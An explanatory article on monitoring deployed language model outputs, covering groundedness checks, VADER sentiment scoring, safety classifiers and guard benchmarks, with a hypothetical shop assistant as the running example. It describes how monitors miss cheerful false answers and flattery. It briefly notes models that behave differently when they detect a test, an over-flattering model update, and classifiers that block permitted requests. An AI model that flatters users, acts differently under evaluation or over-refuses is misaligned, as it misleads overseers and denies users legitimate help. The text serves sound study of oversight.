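# Monitoring language model outputs in production, from sentiment analysers to ground-truth checkers

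## What is an output monitor?

An output monitor is a program that scores a deployed language model's answers and may log, flag or block them. A large language model writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what should follow the text so far. Companies offer these models to the public as search tools, coding assistants and customer-service agents. The writing is usually fluent whether or not it is true, so many companies use an output monitor to check it.

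Monitors differ widely in what they check. A sentiment analyser rates only how positive or negative the tone of a text is. A ground-truth checker compares an answer with a reference, which may be a document, a database record or a known correct answer. Ground truth is the information that a company accepts as correct, and the reference represents it in a particular check.

Most of these products are advertised as catching hallucinations, which are statements by a model that are false or that its source does not support. The term has no settled scope. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a monitor that scores each answer for support in a source text and for relevance to the question. According to the product's documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a low score on either makes the answer a hallucination. For example, if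 someone asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that the capital of the UK is London, the filter can class the reply as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, even though it is true and the source text supports it. Two vendors' figures for "hallucinations caught" may therefore measure different things.

### From question to action

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day. About 1% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. The shop allows returns within 30 days. A customer writes that she bought a kettle 20 days ago and asks whether she can return it.

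Software first searches the shop's help pages for text about returns and gives the model the question and the page it found. This arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, is common in support assistants. The model writes, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of purchase." A copy of that sentence goes to the monitor, which computes a score, say 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score only approximates what the shop wants to know. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an imperfect signal, such as the probability of "safe" that a separate checking model assigns to the text. A monitor turns the signal into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The paper's monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a single fixed threshold. For scores where higher is worse, such as toxicity, a monitor raises the alarm when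 the score rises above the threshold instead. The paper applies its rule while the model is still writing, after each word fragment, reasoning step or turn of the conversation, so that the company can stop a bad answer halfway.

AWS's monitor applies the same logic to a finished answer. The operator sets a minimum score between 0 and 0.99. If the minimum is 0.7, the monitor passes the kettle answer, which scored 0.92, and blocks an answer that scored 0.55. AWS doesn't allow a minimum of 1 because it would block every answer.

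The company chooses what happens after an alarm. The mildest option is to log it. The programmers' reference for the same product, AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, includes a setting under which the filter takes no action and only returns what it detected, so the shop could collect scores for weeks without any customer noticing. The shop could also flag the answer for staff to review, block it and show a fixed message instead, or rewrite it. *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, Gallagher and Kisiala's poster on monitoring in banks, proposes testing each answer before it goes out, keeping the failures for review and training, and generating a more suitable answer for the customer.

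These options differ more than a settings menu suggests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, counts an action as a response only if it changes what the system does. Blocking or masking an answer qualifies, but an alert on its own does not. If nobody at the shop reads the flags, the monitor does not help the customer with the kettle.

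Scores are also useful in aggregate. In *Production monitoring and observability*, Dral and Samuylova suggest alerts on patterns over time, such as a drop in answer quality over the last hour. One answer scoring 0.65 may mean little, but if the hourly average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, it may be because the search over the help pages has broken.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A threshold can fail in two directions, and a company needs separate numbers for each. Suppose that the shop's staff had somehow judged every answer from one day, and that the monitor had produced these counts:

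| | Wrong answers | Good answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of bad answers that the monitor flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Schirmer and colleagues call it by its statistical name, power. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that the monitor flags, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here 800 of 2,780, or about 29%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, which is 1% for the shop.

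This monitor has a false alarm rate of only 2%, which is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. That rate is easily confused with the complement of precision, the share of flags that are mistakes, which is about 71% here because good answers far outnumber bad ones. Moving the threshold to catch some of the 200 bad answers it misses would also add false alarms. According to Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms interrupt users for no reason, while missed failures create a false sense of security.

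To fill in the table, the shop has to know which of the 100,000 answers were wrong. It can find this out for a set of test questions before release, but usually not for the questions customers ask afterwards.

### Why live answers come without an answer key

Before release, staff can write a few hundred questions and attach an approved answer to each. Dral and Samuylova, in *Evaluating generative systems*, call this a "golden set". Evidently AI's *LLM evaluation*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, pairs the question "What is your return policy?" with the target answer "You can return items within 30 days." The test software sends each question to the assistant and compares its answer with the approved one. Many wordings carry the same meaning, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. Testers instead measure word overlap or similarity of meaning, or use another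 language model to judge whether the answers agree. Dral and Samuylova give the example of marking any answer with a similarity below 0.85 as incorrect. Staff can rerun the whole set each time someone edits the assistant's instructions.

Now a customer asks about a kettle she bought 20 days ago, opened, and paid for partly with a gift card. Nobody has written an approved answer to that question. If someone had, the shop could have published that answer instead of having a model generate one.

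The correct answer may turn up later, but the shop can't count on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers. It cites earlier research that found live labels "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A label is a verdict on one answer, such as "right" or "wrong". Fifteen of the sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report the same obstacle, and the review adds that corrective action can remove the label. At the shop, a late label is the complaint that arrives two weeks later, when the warehouse refuses the kettle. A customer who keeps the kettle without complaining leaves no label. If the monitor blocks an answer, the shop never learns what the customer would have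 done with it.

Asking customers is a poor substitute. One participant in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report expected customers to ignore automatic surveys, or only unhappy customers to reply. Staff can judge a random sample, but if 1% of answers are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain only about five wrong ones.

Testing before release does not replace monitoring. Rao and colleagues point out that a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may give different answers to the same input. They also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests that models may behave differently in tests than in live use.

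Drift is a change over time in the questions, the answers or the monitor's own behaviour. For example, the questions change when the shop starts selling furniture, and the answers change when the model's supplier releases an update. Naveed and colleagues separate shifts like these from concept drift, in which the relation between a question and its right answer changes. If the shop cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30, the same answer that was correct yesterday is now false, and no statistic on the questions or the answers will reveal the change.

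Software can check some live answers against a reference document, even when there is no pre-written answer to compare them with. If a customer asks a shop's assistant about returns, for example, software can compare the assistant's claim with the returns policy within moments. The usefulness of this check depends on whether the shop picks the right document. Evidently AI's guide concludes that comparison with ground truth is "inherently offline" and belongs in tests before release, but this is true only when the reference is an approved answer.

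### Tone, groundedness and truth

An answer's tone, groundedness and factual correctness are easy to confuse. Tone is how positive or negative the wording is. Groundedness is whether the supplied source document supports what the answer claims. Factual correctness is whether the claim is true, whatever the document contains. The real policy in all three cases below is 30 days.

| Assistant's answer | Window on the supplied page | Tone | Grounded | Factually correct |
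|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately, we refuse all returns after 30 days." | 30 days | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| "Great news! You have a generous 90 days to send it back." | 30 days | Positive | No | No |
| "You can return your kettle within 60 days of purchase." | 60 days (outdated) | Neutral | Yes | No |

A sentiment analyser set to flag negative answers would pick out the first answer, the only true one of the three. A groundedness check would flag the 90-day answer but pass the 60-day one, which repeats its source, an old page that someone forgot to delete. If the model had been given that page and answered "30 days", the check would have flagged a correct answer.

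AWS's documentation says its check tests whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source", so it judges accuracy only against that source. Groundedness can also be stricter than common sense. In the older of AWS's two versions, reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing lower the score if the source does not state them. For example, "Yes, you still have ten days left" follows from a 30-day window and a 20-day-old purchase, but no policy page would say it.

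### What each monitor needs to see

The three answers suggest a way to put monitors in order, by the information that each one needs.

Some output monitors need only the model's answer. These include sentiment analysers, simple searches for banned words or a competitor's name, and many safety classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into allowed content and named kinds of harmful content. Some safety classifiers also read the customer's question. Monitors that need only the answer can run on all 100,000 answers, whatever the subject, but they cannot tell whether the correct figure is 30 days or 90.

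Other monitors add signals from inside the model, chiefly the probability it gave each word fragment as it wrote. The shop needs a model whose supplier provides those probabilities. They add almost no cost, but in a test on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues found them a clearly weaker guide to errors than a separate checking model. Both kinds of monitor are reference-free, meaning they score an answer without comparing it with a reference. Such a monitor might catch a hesitant wrong answer of "90 days", but it would miss a confident one.

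AWS's check takes a source document, the question and the answer. It compares the answer with the document, so it can catch the invented 90 days. But it treats the document as ground truth, so it misses any error the answer repeats from it, including the 60 days.

To catch that answer, the monitor needs an independent record of the truth, such as the policy database that the shop's returns department uses. The hard part is making sure the record is independent. If it was copied from the same forgotten page, the wrong answer will match it. Someone also has to keep the record current, and many questions that customers ask a shop assistant, such as which kettle would make a nice present, have no record to check against.

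An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade another model's answer. Its place in this order depends on what it receives. It is a reference-free monitor if it receives only the answer, and a ground-truth checker if its instructions also include the current policy. Evidently AI lists LLM judges under both the methods that use ground truth and those that don't.

A company can combine monitors in a cascade, where a cheap monitor checks every answer and passes the ones it flags to a more expensive monitor. This saves money without missing errors only if the first monitor flags the right answers. If the shop puts a sentiment analyser in front of its policy checker, the analyser won't flag the promise of 90 days because its tone is cheerful, and the policy checker, which could have caught the error, will never receive it.

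## What can a sentiment analyser detect?

Researchers and marketers used sentiment analysers on product reviews and social media posts long before companies deployed language models to customers. Vendors of monitoring software now apply the same programs to chatbots, and at least one uses VADER, a design from 2014. Anyone can calculate VADER's scores by hand and so find out exactly which features of an answer affect them.

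### How VADER scores a sentence

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a sentiment analyser built for Twitter posts. The name stands for Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. The program is a list of scored words, with a few rules that adjust the scores to the surrounding text.

To make the list, the researchers gathered more than 9,000 words, emoticons, slang terms and abbreviations such as "LOL". Ten paid raters scored each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The raters had to pass an English reading test, and the researchers discarded batches of ratings that strayed too far from known answers. They kept an entry only if its average rating was not zero and the raters broadly agreed on it, which left just over 7,500 entries. "Great" has a score of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible"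 −2.5. Words not on the list count as 0. socius-org's *VADER*, a guide to the list, reports 15 duplicate entries, including an emoticon listed with scores of both 1.2 and −2.9.

The rules came from a close reading of 800 tweets. Hutto and Gilbert then wrote variants of the same tweet, with and without an exclamation mark for example, and asked 30 people to rate them, which gave a size for several of the effects. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, turned the rules into the version that many programmers use, part of a free language-processing library called NLTK. Its adjustments work as follows:

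| Feature of the text | Adjustment | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifier | Moves the word's score 0.293 further from zero | "extremely good" | 1.9 becomes 2.193 |
| Weakening word | Moves the score 0.293 towards zero | "marginally good" | 1.9 becomes 1.607 |
| Capitals, if other words are in lower case | Moves the score 0.733 further from zero | "a GREAT kettle" | 3.1 becomes 3.833 |
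| Negation up to three words earlier | Multiplies the score by −0.74 | "not great" | 3.1 becomes −2.294 |
| "But" | Halves scores before it and multiplies scores after it by 1.5 | "great kettle, but horrible lid" | 3.1 and −2.5 become 1.55 and −3.75 |
| Exclamation mark | Moves the total 0.292 further from zero for each mark, up to four | "Great!" | 3.1 becomes 3.392 |

The program adds up the adjusted scores. If the total is x, the final score, which the documentation calls the compound score, is

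compound = x / √(x² + 15)

This formula converts any total to a score between −1 and 1. A single "okay" scores 0.9/√(0.81 + 15), or 0.23, and a single "great" scores 0.62. Larger totals bring the score closer to 1 or −1, but it reaches them only when rounded.

The formula starts from a sum, not an average, so a text's length affects its score. Ten uses of "okay" add up to 9 and give a compound score of 0.92, well above the score for a single "great". This matters little for tweets, which are all short. But a support assistant may write one sentence to one customer and four paragraphs to the next, and the longer answer will tend to get a more extreme score even if its tone is no stronger.

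Long answers also cause errors because the NLTK code, when a rated word is repeated, checks the words around its first occurrence every time. In "This kettle is not good for camping. The steel one is good," it therefore treats both uses of "good" as negated.

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on about 4,200 tweets, using the average tone rating from 20 people as the ground truth. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with that average, against 0.888 for an individual rater. At sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER did better than individual raters, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96 against 0.84. These are impressive results for such a simple program, but they measure how well it judges tone, and nobody checked whether the tweets were true. Hutto and Gilbert also tried VADER on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials, which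 express opinions, whereas an answer about a returns policy mostly states facts.

### Two answers worked by hand

Suppose that the shop's assistant tells a customer, "Great news! You have 90 days to return it." The real limit is 30 days, so the answer is false. "Great" contributes 3.1 and the exclamation mark 0.292, while the other words count as 0. The total is 3.392, and the compound score is

3.392 / √(11.506 + 15) = 3.392 / 5.148 = 0.66

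Another customer explains that she was in hospital and missed the deadline. The assistant replies, "That sounds awful, but the 30-day return window has closed." This is true. A teaching notebook by Kelber lists the score of "awful" as −2.0, and the "but" after it halves that to −1.0. Nothing after the "but" has a score, so the result is

−1.0 / √(1 + 15) = −1.0 / 4 = −0.25

A monitor that flags scores below 0 passes the false answer and flags the true one. If the assistant had left out the sympathy and written, "Sorry, the 30-day return window has closed," the result would still have depended on one word. If "sorry" is the only rated word, even a slightly negative rating puts the answer below 0.

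The customer cares most about the number in the first answer, but numbers are not in the word list. Changing "90" to "30" would make the answer true without changing its score of 0.66.

A different threshold would help with only one of the two answers. Hutto and Gilbert counted a text as negative at about −0.05, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a page of the program's documentation, gives −0.5 as the typical value. At −0.5 the shop would no longer flag the reply to the customer who had been in hospital. But to flag the false answer it would need a threshold above 0.66, and then it would also flag every answer that scored lower than "Great news!"

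### Classifiers that learn tone from examples

Many newer sentiment analysers use a transformer instead of a word list. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models, though the ones used for sentiment analysis are usually much smaller. A common choice is RoBERTa, which its developers trained by hiding words in a large collection of text and adjusting the network until it could predict them. Engineers turn it into a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning it on thousands of texts that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative. They adjust the network further until it assigns high probabilities to the right labels.

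The program splits each new answer into word fragments and represents each fragment as a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every fragment's list using the lists of the other fragments, so the same word ends up with different numbers in different sentences. In Hutto and Gilbert's example, "catch" is negative in a sentence about a contract with a catch and neutral in one about a fisherman selling his catch. VADER has one score per word, so it gives "catch" the same score in both sentences, whereas a transformer can distinguish the two uses.

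The last layer produces a raw score for each of the three labels, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all three. If the raw scores for the 90-day answer were 2.0 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for negative, the three powers would be 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. The probabilities would then be 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, and the program would label the answer positive.

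The classifier's percentage is the probability it assigns to a label, whereas VADER's compound score is meant to measure how strong the tone is. The classifier can therefore give a mildly pleasant sentence a 95% probability of being positive. Anyone who switches from one kind of score to the other has to set a new threshold.

A general language model can also classify sentiment without fine-tuning. LangChain's *Monitor Application Sentiment*, a guide for users of the company's monitoring service LangSmith, describes a program that sends each text to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and asks it to answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral". The program records the answer as 1, −1 or 0.

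The original tests give little indication of how much accuracy a shop loses by choosing VADER over a transformer. Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER matched or beat the machine-learning methods of 2014 in most of their comparisons, but those methods were older and simpler than transformers. VADER's clear advantage is its transparency. If it flags an answer, staff can look up the word responsible and change its score. With a transformer, they would have to collect new labelled examples and retrain it.

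The choice makes no difference for the 90-day answer, however, because people who label tone would call that sentence positive, and so would a classifier that agreed with them perfectly.

### Scoring the assistant's answers

LLM Guard, a toolkit that checks language model inputs and outputs, includes a monitor of this kind. According to Protect AI's *Sentiment Scanner*, the monitor runs NLTK's version of VADER on each answer and flags any that score below a threshold, set to 0 in the example code. The shop would get the results above if it copied that example.

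The strongest argument for such a scanner is its low running cost. Protect AI measured an average delay of 0.15 to 0.20 milliseconds for a text of length 61 on three types of rented server. At 0.2 milliseconds per answer, checking the shop's 100,000 daily answers would take 20 seconds of computing time. Longer answers would take more time, but the server cost would still be close to nothing. The shop can check every answer without writing reference answers or paying another company for each check.

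Sometimes the tone itself is the problem. If a customer asks about boiling milk in a kettle and the assistant replies, "That is a horrible idea," VADER scores the reply −0.54. The shop may agree with the advice and still not want its assistant to speak to customers that way, so a flag is useful here. A check against the returns policy would not have produced one. Safety classifiers, rather than sentiment analysers, look directly for outright insults and threats.

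An average sentiment score is more informative than a single score, partly because a language model's tone varies between responses to the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories scored below zero, meaning negative sentiment, but some were positive. When the researchers removed the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, although many stories were still negative.

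The shop could use its own average in the same way. Suppose the average falls from 0.45 to 0.20 the morning after someone edits the assistant's instructions. The edit may have made the assistant curt, but the fall might also have a harmless cause. In January many customers try to return Christmas presents after the deadline, and an assistant that correctly refuses them will sound more negative than it did in December.

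A rise in the average score deserves as much attention as a fall. If the assistant began promising everyone 90 days, positive answers would replace its refusals and the average would go up. Protect AI says its scanner is meant to find texts that are far from neutral, but a rule that flags only scores below a threshold misses the very positive ones. It also misses flattery. A customer who insists that she has 90 days might be told, "Great point! You have 90 days to return it." That answer scores 0.66, the same as the earlier false one, and it also agrees with her because she said so. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 over excessive flattery, which a scanner set to look for negative answers would have rated as good.

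This makes average sentiment a poor target, even if it is a reasonable warning signal. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Features*, the documentation for the monitoring library LangKit, recommends tracking the sentiment of answers. It claims that in customer service, "maintaining a positive sentiment ensures a satisfactory user experience", but offers no measurements to support this. A manager could raise the score by telling the assistant to begin every answer with "Great news!", without making the customers whose returns the warehouse refused any more satisfied.

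The scanner may do no better than chance at finding individual wrong answers. Suppose that 20% of the shop's answers contain an apology or a refusal and score below 0, and that wrong answers are just as cheerful as right ones. The scanner would flag 20,000 answers a day, of which about 200 would be wrong. Its precision would be 1%, the same as the base rate, and staff would find about as many errors by reading 20,000 answers at random. If the assistant's typical mistake is to promise too much, wrong answers will be more cheerful than average, and staff will find fewer errors in the flagged answers than in a random sample of the same size.

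### Tracing a negative tone to the prompt

When the average falls, the cause could be any part of the prompt, which is the text that the shop's software sends to the model. The prompt includes the assistant's standing instructions, a help page and the customer's question. Goethals and colleagues developed a method for finding the responsible part, and one of their three case studies uses VADER scores.

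The method is a systematic version of the experiment with "horrible". The program sends the prompt to the model ten times and averages the scores of the outputs. It then does the same for each sentence in the prompt, with that sentence replaced by underscores. If hiding a sentence moves the average across a chosen threshold, the program reports that sentence as an explanation. It also tries hiding combinations of sentences, starting with the smallest, and stops after finding five explanations or running for 60 seconds.

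In the case study, Goethals and colleagues asked two small open models to continue a text. They reversed the usual scale, so 1 was the most negative score. One prompt was a sarcastic argument about property rights that treated owning a dog as a fundamental freedom. One model's continuations averaged 0.96 and the other's averaged 0.99. Both averages fell to 0.00 when the program hid two sentences, one calling any infringement on dog ownership immoral and the other condemning coercion against a person's dog. Across all the prompts, explanations averaged slightly more than two sentences.

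The scores may be so close to the maximum partly because of VADER's formula, and not only because of the writing. The formula adds up the ratings of individual words, and the models were producing stories, which contain more rated words than short texts do.

Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped change the tone. The original prompts had an average negative score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences the method identified lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of sentences at random lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing which sentences were responsible. This is modest support for using the method to fix prompts, and the dog example is better support for using it to understand them.

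The shop could apply the method to a handful of puzzling cases, but not to live traffic. For a prompt of 20 sentences, the first round takes 210 outputs, because it needs ten for the original prompt and ten with each sentence hidden. The sentence behind a gloomy answer might also be one the shop needs, such as "We refuse all returns after 30 days." If staff deleted it, the answers would sound happier, but the assistant would no longer have the correct limit in its prompt. Staff could instead rewrite it as "We accept returns for 30 days," which states the same rule less harshly.

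### Scoring the customer's messages

Other tools apply sentiment analysis to what the customer writes. PostHog's *Sentiment classification* describes a feature that uses a version of RoBERTa for Twitter posts to label each user message, but not the model's answers. Staff can filter conversations for negative messages and open the ones that look worst. LangChain's guide also shows how to score only the user's question.

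A customer's messages provide a different signal from the assistant's. The assistant's cheerfulness reflects its instructions and training. The customer has the kettle in her kitchen and may know that the advice didn't work. If she writes, "I already tried that and it still leaks," she tells the shop something it couldn't learn by analysing the assistant's tone.

A customer writes her question before she sees the answer, so the question's sentiment can't reflect the answer's quality. If she opens with "My kettle arrived broken and I'm furious," she is angry about the parcel before the assistant has replied. LangChain's program nevertheless attaches the question's score to the record of that exchange, and PostHog calculates a conversation's overall sentiment by averaging every message from the user, including the first. To judge an answer, the shop would need to look at the customer's next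 message, or at the change in sentiment between her question and that message. PostHog's display allows this because it shows a separate score for each step of the conversation. The shop can't judge the last answer this way, because the customer leaves without replying to it.

A classifier's confidence is easy to confuse with the strength of a feeling. PostHog's "intensity" slider, for example, sets a minimum confidence score. Messages at the top of the scale are those the classifier labels with the highest probability, not necessarily those from the angriest customers.

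The customer's reply can also mislead. A customer who is wrongly told she has 90 days to return a kettle will probably write, "Wonderful, thank you!" She will discover the mistake when she tries to return it on day 60. A customer who is correctly told that her time has run out may write, "This is ridiculous." In both cases the sentiment of the reply matches the sentiment of the answer, so combining the two signals adds no information about whether the answer was correct.

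Neither PostHog's guide nor LangChain's gives a figure for how often an unhappy message follows a bad answer. The shop could measure this itself by having staff judge a few thousand answers and comparing their verdicts with the customers' next messages. Suppose 10% of wrong answers and 5% of good ones led to a negative reply. Each day, 100 of the shop's 1,000 wrong answers and 4,950 of its 99,000 good ones would then get a negative reply, so about 2% of negative replies would follow a wrong answer. That is twice the error rate across all answers, so negative replies would help staff find errors, but they would still have to read about 50 of these conversations to find each one.

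Those conversations might still be worth reading. An angry customer is a business problem even when the assistant told her the truth, and 50 complaints about a 30-day limit could persuade the shop to change it. For this purpose, the shop wants to know how customers feel, which is what a sentiment analyser measures.

### Sarcasm, dialect and other languages

Customers' writing is also harder to score than the assistant's, because customers are often sarcastic and a support assistant rarely is. "Great, another three weeks without a kettle" has a compound score of 0.62, because "great" is the only word in it that VADER scores. The NLTK code lists seven phrases with special scores, including "yeah right" at −2, but no list could cover every way of being sarcastic. A transformer is more likely to detect sarcasm, since it can use the rest of the sentence. It would still struggle with "Great service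 as always" from a customer whose last three parcels were late, because the evidence of sarcasm is in her order history.

LangChain's guide warns that predicting sentiment from text has known biases, but doesn't name any. One could arise from the way Hutto and Gilbert built their word list. They recruited raters who had passed a college-level reading test and asked them to choose the score that "most other people" would choose. They paid a bonus to raters who came close to the group's average, and dropped words on which the raters disagreed too much. These steps made the scores consistent, but also favoured the majority's use of each word. If a word is an insult to most English speakers but a compliment in one region or community, the list will either score it as an insult or omit it. Customers from that community could then look angrier than they are, and a shop that gave priority to angry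 customers would be treating people differently because of their dialect. Hutto and Gilbert reported VADER's accuracy by type of text, not by group of writers, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

Other languages cause a more obvious failure. MathWorks' *vaderSentimentScores*, the documentation for another version of VADER, states that it supports only English. If the shop's assistant also serves German customers, most of their words won't be on the list, and a furious complaint could score close to 0. Some words may match by accident, such as "die", a common German word for "the". The shop's overall average would then shift whenever the share of German customers changed, even if customers' moods stayed the same. Calculating a separate average for each language would remove that false signal, but the German average would be meaningless until the shop had a German analyser.

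## What do safety classifiers add?

A safety classifier is trained on texts labelled harmful or harmless, so its score depends mainly on what an answer contains, not on how pleasant it sounds. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that her kettle leaks, and it replies, "What a HORRIBLE kettle! Send it back." This reply is rude about the shop's own stock but harms nobody, and it scores −0.67 under VADER's rules. Another customer asks where the woman who wrote a certain product review lives, and the assistant replies, "Great news! The address is 14 Mill Lane." This reply scores 0.66, although it gives a stranger the woman's home address.

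A classifier trained on examples of leaked personal details could flag the address and let the outburst through. Its developers have to choose the examples carefully, or it will learn the wrong cues. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers trained on more than 1.19 million examples. The team paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Finished chat models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated many of them with models at an earlier stage of training. The team used votes from other Qwen models to label texts that people hadn't labelled, so the classifier learned partly from those models' judgements of harm.

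### Small classifiers with fixed categories

The best-known early classifier was Perspective API, which a team at Google released in 2017 to help publishers screen readers' comments for toxicity, meaning abuse likely to drive people out of a discussion. It was processing about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to the trade publication OODA Loop. It is now a poor choice for a new monitor because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, plans to close it after December 31, 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the closure in *Bye Bye Perspective API* as a loss of research infrastructure, since nobody will be able to repeat a study that relied on its scores. A toxicity score would not have protected the woman in Mill Lane anyway, because the answer contains no abuse.

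Small encoders are still in use. They work like the RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, except that the final layer, called the output head, scores the text for each category of harm. The developers fix these categories during training, and *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes classifiers for Polish, points out that a user cannot give such a model new definitions. If the shop wanted to catch advice on disabling a kettle's safety switch, it would have to retrain the head.

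### Guard models that read the question

Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, used a language model that writes its verdict in words. Later versions have replaced it, but other developers have adopted the design. The guard model's prompt contains a description of the task, a written list of categories, the conversation and the required format for the verdict. Qwen3Guard's list has eight categories for answers:

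- violence
- non-violent crime
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive falsehoods
- copyright violation

For the Mill Lane answer, the guard should output "unsafe", name the personal information category and add that the assistant did not refuse. It can do this because it reads the question as well as the answer. If the customer had asked where to post her kettle, and 14 Mill Lane were the shop's warehouse, the same answer would be harmless.

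The guard's probabilities for the words "safe" and "unsafe" can be turned into a score. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation systems, rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the guard gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.63 and "safe" 0.07, the score would be 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. The shop can set a threshold on that score, as it would for any other monitor.

### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

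OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to apply whatever policy the operator writes. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The shop could write, "Flag any answer that gives one customer's details to another or explains how to disable a safety switch. Allow the shop's own addresses." The model reads the policy with each answer, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. Staff can change the rule and apply it the same day, without collecting new training examples.

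OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives mixed results for two versions of a safety classifier. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and the much larger GPT-5 43.2%. These scores may understate how well all three do on a single policy. A model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 48%. On a simpler public test from 2022, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9%.

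OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model reasoning from a policy. The reasoning also takes time and computing power. For its own products, OpenAI uses a cascade, in which smaller classifiers select the content that a similar internal reasoning model should assess.

A model may not follow a written policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave language models narrow criteria and found that they sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead. For example, some models blocked requests that mentioned a harmful procedure even though the criterion allowed them. A shop that writes its own policy therefore still needs test answers that comply with each rule and others that break it.

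### Checking an answer as the model writes it

Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a guard checks only the finished answer, the customer may already have read the address. The guard could instead reread the growing answer at intervals, but this wastes work because it processes the same text repeatedly. If an answer has 320 tokens (word fragments) and the guard checks it every 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320, for a total of 1,760.

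Qwen3Guard's streaming version attaches two output heads to a language model and processes each token once. One head classifies the customer's question when it is complete. The other uses the text so far to give each new token of the answer probabilities of being safe, controversial or unsafe.

To train the second head, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful answer first became harmful. At each point in an answer, several language models continued the text, and a guard model classified the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that point became a candidate for the start of the harm. This test alone would place the start too early. After "Her home address is", almost every continuation reveals an address, although the text so far has revealed nothing. The team therefore had another model classify the unfinished text without any continuation. The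 first token that failed both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token received the same label.

The classifier raises an alarm when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, its F1 score is about two points lower on average than that of the version that reads complete answers. People also marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the first alarm fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. That is good enough to stop a long set of dangerous instructions, but perhaps not an address, which the customer can read before the sentence ends.

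A streaming classifier also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual scoring rule, which counts the whole answer as unsafe if the classifier raises an alarm at any point. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of one per 10,000 tokens, a 100-token answer would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1,000-token answer almost 10%.

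### Two tests with very different results

Developers usually test their own classifiers, so comparisons by outsiders are valuable. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom sells such systems, compared 33 of them from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026). Their test of answers used 1,000 harmful examples in ten categories and 300 harmless ones. One language model wrote the examples and another paraphrased them. They added the paraphrasing after a small model from Mistral scored a suspicious 97% in an early run. A Mistral model had also written the examples, and the small model's score fell to 94% once they were paraphrased.

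Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, set a harder task. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents and wrote test cases in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean and Canadian French. The harmful answers break a specific rule in plausible, often professional language. The harmless ones engage with the same questions but stay within the rule. Two classifiers that did well in the first test did badly here:

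| Classifier | Recall, obvious harms | False alarm rate, obvious harms | Recall, regional rules | False alarm rate, regional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 3% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 24% | 17% |

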